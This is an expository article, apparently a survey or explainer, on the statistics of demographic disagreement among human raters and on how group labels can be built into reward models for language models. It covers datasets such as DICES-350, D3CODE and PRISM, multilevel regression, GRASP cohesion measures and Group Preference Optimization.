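A developer short of raters could use a language model to fill in the missing labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which comparisons to put to people and which to leave to an AI system that predicts each person's choice from a profile. In a training experiment with synthetic personas, the method gave priority to a designated group and to poorly represented personas. Using true labels for 20% of the comparisons closed 75–86% of the average gap in predictive quality between training on AI labels alone and training on true labels alone.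 This may be a sensible way to stretch a training budget, but it doesn't increase the number of people sampled. If the AI system is inclined to predict that older people like bluntness, its labels will show that preference whether or not older people have it.

### What a forced choice hides

Besides a firm split or general indecision, a 60:40 result may hide ties, because some people see no difference between the answers and click on one only because the form won't let them continue otherwise. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which of these possibilities each way of asking can separate. They code a choice of the first answer as +1 and of the second as −1, so a rater who picks the first answer 90% of the time has a long-run average of 0.8. For each comparison they then define three quantities:

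- **μ**, the mean of the raters' long-run averages, which is the overall preference.
- **τ**, the variance of those averages, which is the lasting disagreement between raters.
- **α**, the share of responses that are really ties, refusals or abstentions.

Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If 60% of choices go to the first answer, μ is 0.2, but τ could be anything from 0 to 0.96 and α anything from 0 to 0.8, as long as their sum is no more than 0.96.

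Asking the same person twice does reveal τ, through a simple identity:

(chance that two raters disagree) − (chance that one rater disagrees with himself or herself) = τ/2

Labels from two different raters are independent draws from the whole population, while two labels from one rater share whatever is stable in that rater. The gap between the two rates of disagreement therefore measures the stable part. In each of these populations, 60% of all choices go to the blunt answer:

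| Population | Two raters disagree | One rater disagrees with self | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters always pick blunt, 40% never do | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| Half pick blunt 90% of the time, half 30% | 48% | 30% | 0.36 |
| Everyone picks blunt 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0 |

In the middle row, 0.48 − 0.30 = 0.18, and twice that is 0.36. Without repeats, the company would see only the 48%.

Repeats can't reveal α, because a rater with no preference who clicks at random looks the same as one whose real preference keeps changing. A "no preference" button can reveal it. With the button, the 60:40 result might become 40% for the blunt answer, 20% for the gentle one and 40% for neither, which gives 60:40 again if the last 40% is split evenly. But the button can't reveal τ, since someone who chooses the blunt answer today might choose the gentle one tomorrow. A developer who wants all three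 quantities needs both the button and repeats, although Saravanan and colleagues suggest that repeating a smaller calibration subset is enough.

They tested the theory only on synthetic data generated from the constructions in their proofs. They created three situations, one with mostly noise, one with mostly lasting disagreement and one with mostly ties, and gave all three the same forced-choice results. A rule that used only the forced choices identified the situation barely better than guessing. Adding only repeats or only abstentions separated some of the situations, and adding both separated all three. This confirms that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but can't show that real raters satisfy them.

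The identity assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's stable tendencies. Someone who remembers the first answer and repeats it for consistency will look more settled than they are, which inflates τ. The theory also assumes that people forced to break a tie are equally likely to choose either answer, but they may favour whichever is on the left. And τ counts every lasting difference, including a steady disagreement about what "helpful" means, without showing whether the differences are related to group membership.

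The little evidence on how often people contradict themselves suggests that developers shouldn't ignore the problem. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two raters choosing between two answers can be expected to disagree at most half the time. If people typically contradicted themselves 32% of the time, lasting differences between raters could account for at most 18 of those 50 percentage points, but ten people are too few to establish what is typical. In the safety study *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023), 19 raters labelled chatbot conversations in two phases four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times, including one who did so 3,199 times. These are counts rather than rates, so they can't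 be used in the identity.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for accidental repeats in existing data. One person had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a friendly offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They note that such inconsistency can't be measured in more widely used preference datasets, because the same person rarely judges the same output twice.

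### Three ways to share out the items

Three public datasets that record rater demographics show the trade-offs a developer faces in choosing a design. DICES-350 and D3CODE contain judgements of safety and offensiveness, while PRISM contains ratings of competing answers, which are closer to what a reward model normally learns from.

| | DICES-350 | D3CODE | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 104 in the United States, after exclusions | 4,309 in 21 countries | 1,500, born in 75 countries |
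| Material | 350 chatbot conversations | 4,554 social media comments | Answers to the participants' own prompts |
| Who judges what | Everyone judges everything | Each rater judges 40 comments | Each person judges answers in their own conversations |
| Response | Yes, no or unsure, on 16 safety questions | Five-point scale or "I do not understand" | Slider, recorded as 1 to 100 |

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had every rater judge every conversation, so a difference between two groups can't come from the material. Raters could also answer "unsure" instead of being forced to choose, though that answer doesn't distinguish a tie from a lack of knowledge. The dataset's weakness is its small number of raters. The plan called for ten in each of 12 combinations of age and race, and the four racial groups in that plan ended up with between 21 and 25 members each. If these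 raters varied as much as those in the earlier example, a comparison between two groups of 22 would have a standard error of about 0.15. An analyst who treated each group's 7,700 ratings as independent would calculate 0.02.

For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) instead recruited more than 500 people in each of eight world regions and gave each person a small part of the material, so that at least three people from every region judged each comment. With the same assumed variation, the standard error would be about 0.03 for an overall comparison of two regions, but about 0.9 for a single comment with three raters per region. A developer could use such data to estimate how regions differ on average, but not to establish what a region thinks of a particular comment.

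Both datasets consist largely of difficult material. The DICES conversations come from people who were trying to provoke the chatbot into unsafe answers. Earlier toxicity scores suggested that half of the D3CODE comments would divide opinion, and another 40% mention groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Choosing contested items finds disagreement efficiently, but the size of a group difference on these items may be a poor guide to its size in everyday use.

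Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let participants decide what to talk about. Each was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial. Up to four language models answered the opening prompt, the participant rated the answers, and the highest-rated model continued the conversation. The ratings therefore concern things people chose to ask, which helps a developer who wants to know how satisfied different users are.

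This freedom complicates claims about what a group prefers, because groups choose different topics. Older participants, for instance, talked about elections and travel more than younger ones. Suppose that people of every age prefer the blunt answer 70% of the time on travel and 40% of the time on relationships. If 80% of older people's prompts concern travel and the rest relationships, they will choose the blunt answer 64% of the time. If only 30% of younger people's prompts concern travel and the rest relationships, they will choose it 49% of the time, a gap of 15 points even though both groups have the same preferences on each topic. Later turns add to the problem, since each person then rates answers from a model they already picked.

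Kirk and colleagues grouped similar prompts into neighbourhoods and found that most contained as wide a mix of people as random sampling would produce. In one, seven religious and seven non-religious people had all asked whether God exists. Comparing people within such neighbourhoods removes much of the confounding but leaves few people to compare. Adjusting for broad topics is easier, although the study's clustering left 30% of the opening prompts without a topic.

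A developer could combine the designs by having every rater judge a common set of comparisons, some of them twice, and then write their own prompts. The developer would use the common set to test whether the groups differ on the same material, and the personal prompts to test whether that difference matters for what people ask.

### Whether the raters stand for their group

All of these comparisons are between people who signed up to rate things. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) argues that workers on crowdworking platforms such as Mechanical Turk don't represent most populations of interest, including those of the places where the workers live, and that recruiting a diverse set of workers doesn't solve this.

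Matching the sample to a census helps with the matched attributes. PRISM includes samples from the United Kingdom and the United States matched on age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained and the dataset as a whole leans white, Western and educated. *Fake News Detection via Wisdom of Synthetic & Representative Crowds* (2024) used quotas on the survey platform Lucid to recruit 2,030 Americans who were reasonably close to the census on each attribute taken separately. This is more encouraging than Mechanical Turk's record. But matching each attribute separately doesn't guarantee the right number of, say, older women without degrees, and a sample can match on age and gender while its members are unusual in other ways.

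Skew in a sample distorts a group comparison most when it differs between the groups. If crowdworkers of every age were more comfortable with technology than their peers, and this raised everyone's ratings by the same amount, the gap between old and young would stay the same. But older people use crowdwork platforms less, which is why Davani and colleagues set a minimum share for people aged 50 and over, and those who do use them may be unlike others their age. Among the participants in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), who were recruited through the platform Prolific, the typical level of education differed by language, so comparing speakers of two languages would partly compare levels of schooling. D3CODE required every rater to report good English, which let them all read the same comments but selected a broad section of the public in Australia and a much narrower one in Egypt.

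Weighting can correct for a skew that the developer has measured, but it makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 80% of a company's raters over 65 have degrees, compared with 30% of all people over 65 in its market. Raters with degrees prefer the blunt answer 70% of the time, and the others prefer it 45% of the time. The raw average is 65%, and the weighted average is 52.5%. Each rater without a degree now counts more than nine times as much as a rater with one. By a standard formula, the weighted average from 100 such raters is only about as precise as an unweighted average from 39. Weighting can't correct for anything the company didn't measure, such as an interest in technology.

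Experience as a rater is one such difference. *Pushback in a Haystack* notes that many Prolific workers have labelled data for AI companies before and may have absorbed those companies' ideas of a good answer. Instructions can help counter this influence. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which 3,603 people in five countries were told to rank answers by their own preferences and values. However, they all came through a data-labelling platform, and the instruction doesn't make them a typical sample.

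Quality checks also change the sample. Of the 5,154 people recruited through Lucid, only 2,196 passed the attention checks. In DICES-350, the published counts imply that the exclusions removed 14 of 61 men but only 5 of 62 women. The men may well have been less careful, since raters could be excluded for working suspiciously fast. But they could also be excluded for giving every conversation the same label, which a careful rater could do, so a comparison of men with women depends partly on the researchers' exclusion rules.

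Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering out inconsistent raters can shift the results even if it removes similar shares of each group. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, demographic attributes barely predicted who was inconsistent. Yet the less consistent half of the raters rated harm about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of this may be due to the limits of the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Either way, a developer should report the group difference both with and without the excluded raters.

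The company could check its source of raters more directly by giving the same comparisons to a large enough random sample of people over 65 from outside the platform. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues recruited raters from two platforms and saw some differences between them that were not statistically significant, but the smaller pool had only about 25 raters, too few to show that the source made no difference.

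## Measuring how much disagreement lies between groups

Suppose the company has recruited enough raters, from a good enough source, to be sure that people over 65 rate blunt answers higher on average than people under 40 do. How well it can predict one person's ratings from that person's age depends on how much people differ within each age group.

### Splitting the variance

The spread of raters' personal averages has two parts:

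total variance = variance between groups + variance within groups

In the earlier example, the means of two equal-sized groups differ by 0.2, and the personal averages within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5. Each group's mean is 0.1 from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The variance within groups is 0.5² = 0.25. The group label therefore explains 0.01 of the total variance of 0.26, or about 4%.

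Another way to see how little this is would be to pick one person at random from each group. The difference between the two is 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71. If personal averages follow a bell curve, the member of the higher group outscores the other only 61% of the time, when a coin flip would manage 50%. Larger gaps, with the same spread within groups, give these figures:

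| Gap between groups | Variance the group explains | Chance that a member of the higher group outscores a member of the lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 76% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 92% |

Recruiting more raters wouldn't make guesses based on age more accurate. With 100,000 raters, the company would know the gap of 0.2 almost exactly, and those guesses would still be wrong for 39% of such pairs. But a gap this small can matter for a decision about the whole group, such as which default style to give a million customers over 65.

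The percentage also depends on which variance the analyst splits. In the example, each rater's labels vary around that rater's average with a standard deviation of 1. The group therefore explains 0.01 of the 1.26 total variance in single labels, or less than 1%, even though the people and the gap are the same. Some of this variation within raters is inconsistency. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks.

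With few raters, chance inflates the percentage. The average of ten raters almost never matches their group's true mean exactly, so even if two groups had identical tastes, a sample of ten raters from each would on average put 1/19 of the variance, about 5%, between the groups. That is more than the true share in the example. For N raters in k groups, the share expected by chance is (k − 1)/(N − 1). For 40 raters spread over 16 attribute profiles, it is 15/39, so profiles unrelated to taste would appear to explain about 38% of the differences between raters. Adjusted R² and similar statistics correct for this, and a developer who reports a variance share should use one of them.

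### How much rater attributes explain

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, calculated such shares for ten sets of labels, on tasks ranging from toxicity to irony. They used a regression with a separate baseline for each text to predict the label from the rater's attributes. The attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variance. The share exceeded 10% in only one dataset, which covered raters' attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics.

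POPQUORN, a dataset that includes Reddit comments rated for offensiveness by people in the United States, is typical. The raters' attributes explained 2.9% of the variance in offensiveness ratings and differences between comments explained another 29%, leaving 68% unexplained. Attributes account for about 4% of the variance that doesn't come from differences between comments. The rest of that variance combines lasting personal differences and inconsistency, which this regression doesn't separate.

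Attributes can predict individuals much better than this in other settings. Hu and Collier's regression explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election, but its predictors included attitudes and behaviour, so demographics alone may not explain that much. The regressions left out interactions between attributes, and including them could raise the shares of variance explained somewhat.

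Which attributes matter depends on the question. Xu and Jurgens report that demographics don't consistently explain how people label less socially charged material, such as the similarity of two words. For broad social values, country seems to matter most. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare pairs of groups that differed in one attribute. Changing the country usually shifted the distribution of answers more than changing another attribute. If ties are rare, its effect sizes imply that country had the larger effect in about 92% of comparisons with gender, and in 82% to 85% of those with age, education or income. These results are a reason to record country, but they only rank attributes against one another. People within a country may still differ far more than countries do.

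### Giving each rater a baseline

Multilevel regression separates a group's effect from the habits of its members. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

rating = overall average + β × group + u(rater) + v(item) + noise

The coefficient β is the gap between the groups. The term u is a random intercept for each rater, which allows some people to be harsher than others whatever their group. The regression models these intercepts as normally distributed around zero and estimates their spread. The term v is the same kind of intercept for each item, since some comments offend nearly everyone.

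Without u, the regression counts a harsh rater's 50 labels as 50 separate pieces of evidence about the group, an error called pseudoreplication. Including u lets the regression attribute the harshness to that rater, and the estimate of β becomes precise only if many members of the group supply labels.

POPQUORN shows how much this matters. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected 13,036 offensiveness ratings from 262 people, about 50 each. Their regression had a random intercept for each comment but none for each rater, and it showed significant effects of gender, race and age. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reproduced this regression and then added random intercepts for raters. Before the change, 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant. Afterwards, none were. Four of them show what happened:

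| Raters | Estimate without rater intercepts (standard error) | Estimate with rater intercepts (standard error) | p-value with rater intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or African American | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic or Latino | −0.406 (0.078) | −0.397 (0.279) | 0.16 |
| Non-binary | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) | 0.29 |
| Aged 30–34 | −0.279 (0.042) | −0.277 (0.150) | 0.07 |

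The estimates hardly changed, but their standard errors grew about 3.5-fold. With about 50 labels per rater, that increase implies an intracluster correlation of roughly 0.24, close to the 0.2 in the earlier sample-size example.

These results don't show that the groups agree. The 95% interval for Black raters runs from about −0.13 to 0.50, so the data are compatible with no gap and with a gap of half a point on a five-point scale. The age results are more suggestive of a difference, because eight of the nine estimates are negative and three have p-values below 0.08. But all nine estimates use the same age band as the baseline. With 262 raters in ten bands, that band might hold only about 26 people, and a few unusual ones could have produced the whole pattern.

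Gender effects have been similarly fragile in other studies. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) compared an ordinary regression on tweet labels with one that had random intercepts for raters and tweets, in which gender had no significant effect. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) also used rater intercepts, and an initially significant effect of gender on labels of sexism was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Attitudes predicted the labels better. Raters with higher scores for social dominance (a preference for hierarchy between groups) and for neosexism (a modern form of sexist attitude) labelled less material as sexist.

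### Which effects survive in four datasets

Maurer and colleagues' main analysis covers four English datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive text. Their regressions included the raters' demographics and attitudes, hundreds of measures of the text (such as the number of slurs), and interactions, which let the effect of one variable depend on another. Every regression also had random intercepts for raters and items.

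Testing so many effects, 455 for POPQUORN alone, invites false positives. Maurer and colleagues therefore used a Bayesian method that pulls small or uncertain effects strongly towards zero, and counted an effect as surviving only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. (Given the model's assumptions, the true effect has a 90% chance of lying in that interval.)

| Dataset | Raters | What they analysed | Rater characteristics that survived by themselves |
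|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN | 262 | The offensiveness ratings | None |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 1,385 | The full dataset | None |
| D3CODE | 4,309 | Two random halves of the raters | In both halves, only "care", a moral concern for protecting the vulnerable |
| CTDP | 10,958 | Three subsets, about 16% of the data | In all three, whether the rater was fine with seeing the comment and whether it should be removed |

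None of the characteristics in the last column is demographic. The two from CTDP are barely explanations, though, because they record the rater's reaction to the comment they were labelling. Someone who wants a comment removed has probably found it toxic, so a developer couldn't use these answers to predict what a new person would think of a new comment. "Care" is more useful because a questionnaire can measure it in advance.

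Demographics mattered mostly in combination with another rater trait or with the words in the text. In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones, so an overall comparison of old and young would hide both differences. In D3CODE, about 40% of the surviving effects were interactions between a rater characteristic and certain words in the text. In one of these, women appeared to rate comments containing slurs about prostitution as more offensive than men did. A developer who checks only whether some groups give harsher ratings overall would miss all of these effects.

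But an interaction can also come from how a dataset was put together. In Measuring Hate Speech, Hindu raters appeared to find texts with many unclassifiable words (slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters) less hateful. Maurer and colleagues inspected the data and found that these texts happened to have more Hindu raters, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A group-conditioned reward model trained on such data could easily learn to predict that Hindus tolerate hateful slang.

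Only about half of the surviving effects appeared in both halves of D3CODE, even though the halves contained similar mixes of people who had judged the same comments under the same instructions. Maurer and colleagues take the effects that appeared in only one half as a sign of variation within groups, but limited data may be as much of a cause. If every effect were real and each half had a two-in-three chance of detecting it, 4/9 of the effects would appear in both halves and another 4/9 in only one, so half of the detected effects would recur. Either way, a developer who finds an effect in one sample of raters can't count on seeing it in the next.

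The interactions have a further weakness, which matters more for reward models than for ratings. A rater's general harshness cancels out of a choice between two answers, so random intercepts do little there. What remains is how much each rater cares about a quality such as bluntness, and a regression on choices should allow for personal differences in that:

score gap = (β + γ × group + s(rater)) × difference in bluntness

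Here β is the average taste for bluntness, γ is the group difference and s is a random slope, which measures how far a rater's taste departs from the group's. Leaving out s makes the estimate of γ look too precise, just as leaving out u did for the gap in ratings. Maurer and colleagues left out random slopes because fitting them was computationally infeasible (even without them, some models took more than ten days to run). The interaction between age and hateful words in POPQUORN is therefore estimated from the same 262 people as the demographic effects that vanished, but the model has no random slopes to guard against this false precision.

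Maurer and colleagues state other limits. They studied one kind of task in one language, and could use only the characteristics that the datasets recorded. They didn't model raters' inconsistency or the effect of the batch in which a comment appeared. Many comments had raters only from majority groups, which may distort the estimates for everyone else. They also describe their method as conservative, and some effects might have survived in CTDP if they could have analysed all of it at once. Such a method tends to shrink real but modest gaps, like the 0.2 in the example, towards zero.

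### Agreement within and across groups

GRASP, whose permutation test appeared earlier, measures agreement instead of average ratings. It compares raters item by item, so it can detect two groups that are equally harsh overall but object to different things. Prabhakaran and colleagues define three quantities:

- **In-group cohesion**: how much members of a group agree with one another.
- **Cross-group cohesion**: how much they agree with people outside the group.
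- **Group association index**: the first divided by the second.

Their main measure of in-group cohesion is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A related statistic measures agreement between raters from different groups. If the group is irrelevant, the index should be close to 1. They apply the permutation test to the index and report separately which results remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

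An index below 1 means that members agree more with outsiders than with one another. This can happen when a group is more divided than outsiders are. Suppose 60% of a group calls a conversation safe and 40% calls it unsafe, while 90% of outsiders call it safe and 10% call it unsafe. Two members of the group then disagree 48% of the time, but a member and an outsider disagree only 42% of the time.

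Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to DICES-350 and to the D3CODE data, which they call D3. In DICES-350, no age group or gender stood out. Among racial groups only Latine raters did, with an index of 1.139 that was significant before the correction but not after it. Combinations of attributes gave more extreme results:

| Group | Raters | Cohesion within | Cohesion across | Index | Significant after correction? |
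|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men (DICES-350) | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| Latine women (DICES-350) | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
| Black women (DICES-350) | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women (DICES-350) | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
| Asian women (DICES-350) | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |
| Sinosphere, over 50 (D3) | 104 | 0.137 | 0.061 | 2.225 | Yes |
| Western Europe, 18–30 (D3) | 259 | 0.177 | 0.126 | 1.402 | Yes |
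| Sinosphere, 30–50 (D3) | 228 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 0.405 | Yes |

The Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries) has an overall index of 1.002, which suggests that the region is irrelevant. But its two older age groups are at opposite extremes of the table, and members of the 30–50 group agree with each other barely more than they would by chance. A reward model labelled "Sinosphere, 30–50" would learn an average of people who agree little about what counts as offensive.

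Other regions look more coherent. The index was 1.361 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.307 for North America and 1.222 for Western Europe, all significant after correction. Each region had more than 500 raters, so these figures deserve more weight than those from DICES-350. The DICES-350 result for White men comes from only nine people, who called conversations safe nearly three times as often as unsafe. The permutation test indicates that nine raters drawn at random from the same pool would be unlikely to be so distinctive, but it can't show that these nine resemble other White men.

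A high index also doesn't guarantee that the group label predicts individuals well. People over 50 in the Sinosphere have the highest index in the table, but their internal agreement is only 0.137 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The ratio is high because their agreement with outsiders is even lower. Developers should therefore look at both cohesion figures as well as the index.

How cohesive a group appears also depends on the measure. On average, 74% of White raters in DICES-350 chose their group's most common answer, the highest share among the five racial groups. By Krippendorff's alpha, however, they tied with Asian raters as the least cohesive. Alpha discounts agreement that would be expected by chance when raters tend to favor the same answer, and White men in particular leaned towards "safe".

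### Whether groups want different things from a chatbot

Nearly all of this evidence concerns offensive or unsafe text. Reward models are mostly trained on preferences between ordinary answers, where there is less evidence about group differences and the results are more mixed.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom talk to two anonymous language models side by side and choose between them. Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank among the 28 models by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18–34 and fifth among those over 55, and in the UK it fell from second to tenth.

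Pseudoreplication is unlikely to explain this, because the study collected only about one comparison per person. Ranks can exaggerate differences, though. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preferences could move them several places. If a model won 55% of its comparisons among younger people and 45% among older people, its rank might change a great deal, but age would explain only 1% of the variance in individual choices. People also chose their own topics, so some of the age difference may reflect what they talked about. (All three authors work at Prolific, the platform that supplied the participants.)

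In *HUMT DUMT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) looked at a single trait, how human an answer sounds. Their measure, HumT, uses an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said". "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. In PRISM, the answers people preferred were on average 4% less human-like by this measure than the answers they rejected. Cheng and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in this preference by race, gender, age or familiarity with language models.

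They conclude that demographics don't explain the preference, but they report this null result in one sentence, without effect sizes or margins of error, so a reader can't tell how large a difference the data rule out. Differences between groups are much harder to detect than an overall preference. If the participants split into two equal groups, the difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the overall average. Detecting a group difference half as large as the average preference, with the same certainty, would take 16 times as many people. The preference also varies by topic (for greetings, the preferred answers were 3% more human-like than the rejected ones), so groups could differ on some topics and still look alike when an analyst pools them all.

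A null result on one trait doesn't carry over to others either. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) also analysed PRISM, with random effects for users and conversations. It tested whether the effects of seven traits on an answer's score varied by age, gender or ethnicity, and three of the 21 combinations passed its strict threshold for evidence. People under 45 marked down toxic answers and personal stories more than older people did, and White participants rewarded reasoning and nuance more than others did. There was no clear difference for affinity, compassion or respect, which fits the result for human-like tone.

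Even the differences that passed the threshold may be less certain than they look, because the description of the analysis includes no random slopes for users. Most are also differences of degree. The extra weight that White participants gave to reasoning was about a quarter of its average effect, so a reward model with an ethnicity label would probably favour the better-reasoned answer under either label. One attitude was at least as informative as any demographic attribute. Participants who thought an AI system should reflect their values cared less about reasoning and more about curiosity, and both differences passed the threshold.

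Even a precise estimate of zero difference between groups would not show that people agree. Suppose half the people of every age like a warm, chatty assistant and the other half dislike it. A comparison of age groups would find no difference, and adding an age label would not improve the reward model. If a company concluded that its users shared a preference and chose one tone for everyone, half of them would dislike it.

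## Putting the group label into the reward model

Once a company has found a group difference worth modelling, it has to decide how the group label will change the scores. The main choice is how much of the model the groups should share. Sharing nearly all of it lets each group benefit from all the data, but the label may then have no effect on the scores. With a separate model for each group, the label matters a great deal, but a small group's model may learn only the tastes of a couple of raters.

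### Five ways to use a label

| Method | What the groups share | What it can lose | Where individual raters leak in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description in the prompt | The whole model | Any evidence from the group's members | Nowhere, since the company's raters supply no data |
| Attributes as input text during fine-tuning | All the weights | Small groups' differences | Through a description that fits only one rater |
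| Group-specific layers | Everything except one layer | Differences within the group | Through the layer of a small group |
| A separate model or adapter per group | The starting model | Lessons from other groups' data | Through all the training data of a small group |
| A module that infers preferences from examples | The module | Anything the examples don't reveal | Through examples that average only a few people |

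Much of the research on these methods is about models that predict survey answers rather than score a chatbot's answers, but both kinds of model can receive group information in the same ways.

The easiest method is to describe the group in the prompt, such as by asking a language model to judge two answers as someone over 65 would. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, tested three wordings on OpinionQA, a collection of about 500 Pew Research Center survey questions, for 22 American groups. They measured how much probability would have to move between answers, and how far, to turn the model's prediction into the group's real distribution. With its best wording, Llama-2-7B had an average distance of 0.173, hardly better than the 0.178 from giving every answer equal probability. Random resamples of the respondents had a distance of 0.031.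 The larger Llama-3-70B reached 0.138, and today's much stronger models may do better. But prompting can only use what the model learned about the group in earlier training, including stereotypes.

Fine-tuning on the group's own answers can correct those ideas. Suh and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 3,229 other Pew questions, with the group's name in the prompt, and reduced the distance to 0.106. Because the groups share all the weights, a model could improve by learning how Americans answer surveys in general and ignoring the label. To test for this, Suh and colleagues gave the model wrong labels. The further the label's education level was from a group's real one, the worse the predictions fitted that group, much as real people's answers differ more between distant levels. The model also improved on age groups not named in the training data, probably because it had already learned something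 about what "65+" means.

Each of these labels named one attribute. A developer could instead list a rater's whole attribute profile, but that profile may describe only one person, and *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that such profiles barely improve predictions for raters who weren't in the training data.

With group-specific layers, most of the model is still shared by everyone. Orlikowski and colleagues tested such a design and found no significant benefit. In it, a comment passes through a shared language model, then a layer for the rater's group, then a layer for the individual rater. The individual layer can absorb personal habits, so the group layer can learn what members have in common. In a reward model without individual layers, the group layer would have to absorb those habits too. The group layer may also have very little data. Only 23 of the 5,002 raters in that study identified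 as non-binary, and at the average of about 22 labels each, they would have supplied some 500 labels. If their group layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, as is usual for the smaller version of the language model used in the study, it has nearly 600,000 weights to learn from those labels.

A further step is to train a separate model for each group. A version that needs less compute freezes one model and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each group, as *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* does. Either way, the women's model learns nothing from men's labels, even about qualities that both groups value. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that very fine-grained groups may lack the data for reliable training.

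The way the developer uses the separate models can make this worse. *APPA* (2026) describes an earlier method that learns one reward model per group and updates the AI system at each step for whichever group is doing worst. The aim is fairness, but if the worst-off group has three raters, those three people may determine how the system behaves for everyone.

### How Group Preference Optimization works

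The fifth method trains one module on many groups, then adapts it to a new group from a few examples. Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Group Preference Optimization*, introduced the best-known version, usually shortened to GPO. It works as follows:

1. **Compute the group's answers.** For each survey question, the developer calculates the share of the group that chose each option. If 600 of 1,000 people over 65 chose the blunt answer, the targets are 0.6 for blunt and 0.4 for gentle.
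2. **Turn the text into numbers.** A language model converts each question, together with one of its options, into a list of numbers x. The share y is the value to predict.
3. **Split the data.** The training program picks a group at random and divides its data into m context points, whose shares the module receives, and target points, whose shares it has to predict. The number m varies, so the module practises with few examples and with many. All the options for a question go to the same side of the split. Otherwise the module could work out the 0.4 by subtracting 0.6 from 1.
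4. **Predict the hidden shares.** The module is a small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use. It replaces each hidden share with a zero and predicts it from the context points. It ignores the order of the examples, and no target can influence another.
5. **Adjust the module and repeat.** The program changes the module's weights to make the true shares more probable, then picks another group.

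For a new group, the developer supplies some of that group's answers as context. The module predicts the rest without further training, and a last step makes the shares for each question add up to 1. Training maximises

L(θ) = E over g and m [ Σ log p_θ( yᵢ | x₁ … xₙ, y₁ … yₘ ) ],  summing over i = m+1 … n

where θ stands for the module's weights, g for the group and n for the number of data points. E means the average over random choices of g and m.

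The module doesn't need the group's name because it uses context examples instead. This makes stereotypes about the name less likely to affect the result, but the result then depends on who supplied the examples. The formula also has no term for the number of people behind a share. A share of 0.67 counts the same whether it comes from three raters or 3,000, so the module can treat three people's habits as a group's preferences.

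The formula also doesn't include any individual. The target for blunt answers among people over 65 is 0.6 whether Ruth is one of the 600 who prefer them or one of the 400 who don't, so even a perfect score doesn't show what she wants.

Zhao and colleagues separately tested GPO on individuals. They took 100 people from each of 15 surveys, gave the module 12 of each person's answers and had it predict another 18. GPO was more accurate than the alternatives. Each person was treated as a group, and the module learned from that person's own answers. The result is evidence that GPO can personalise a model when a developer has such answers, but not that a group's average predicts its members.

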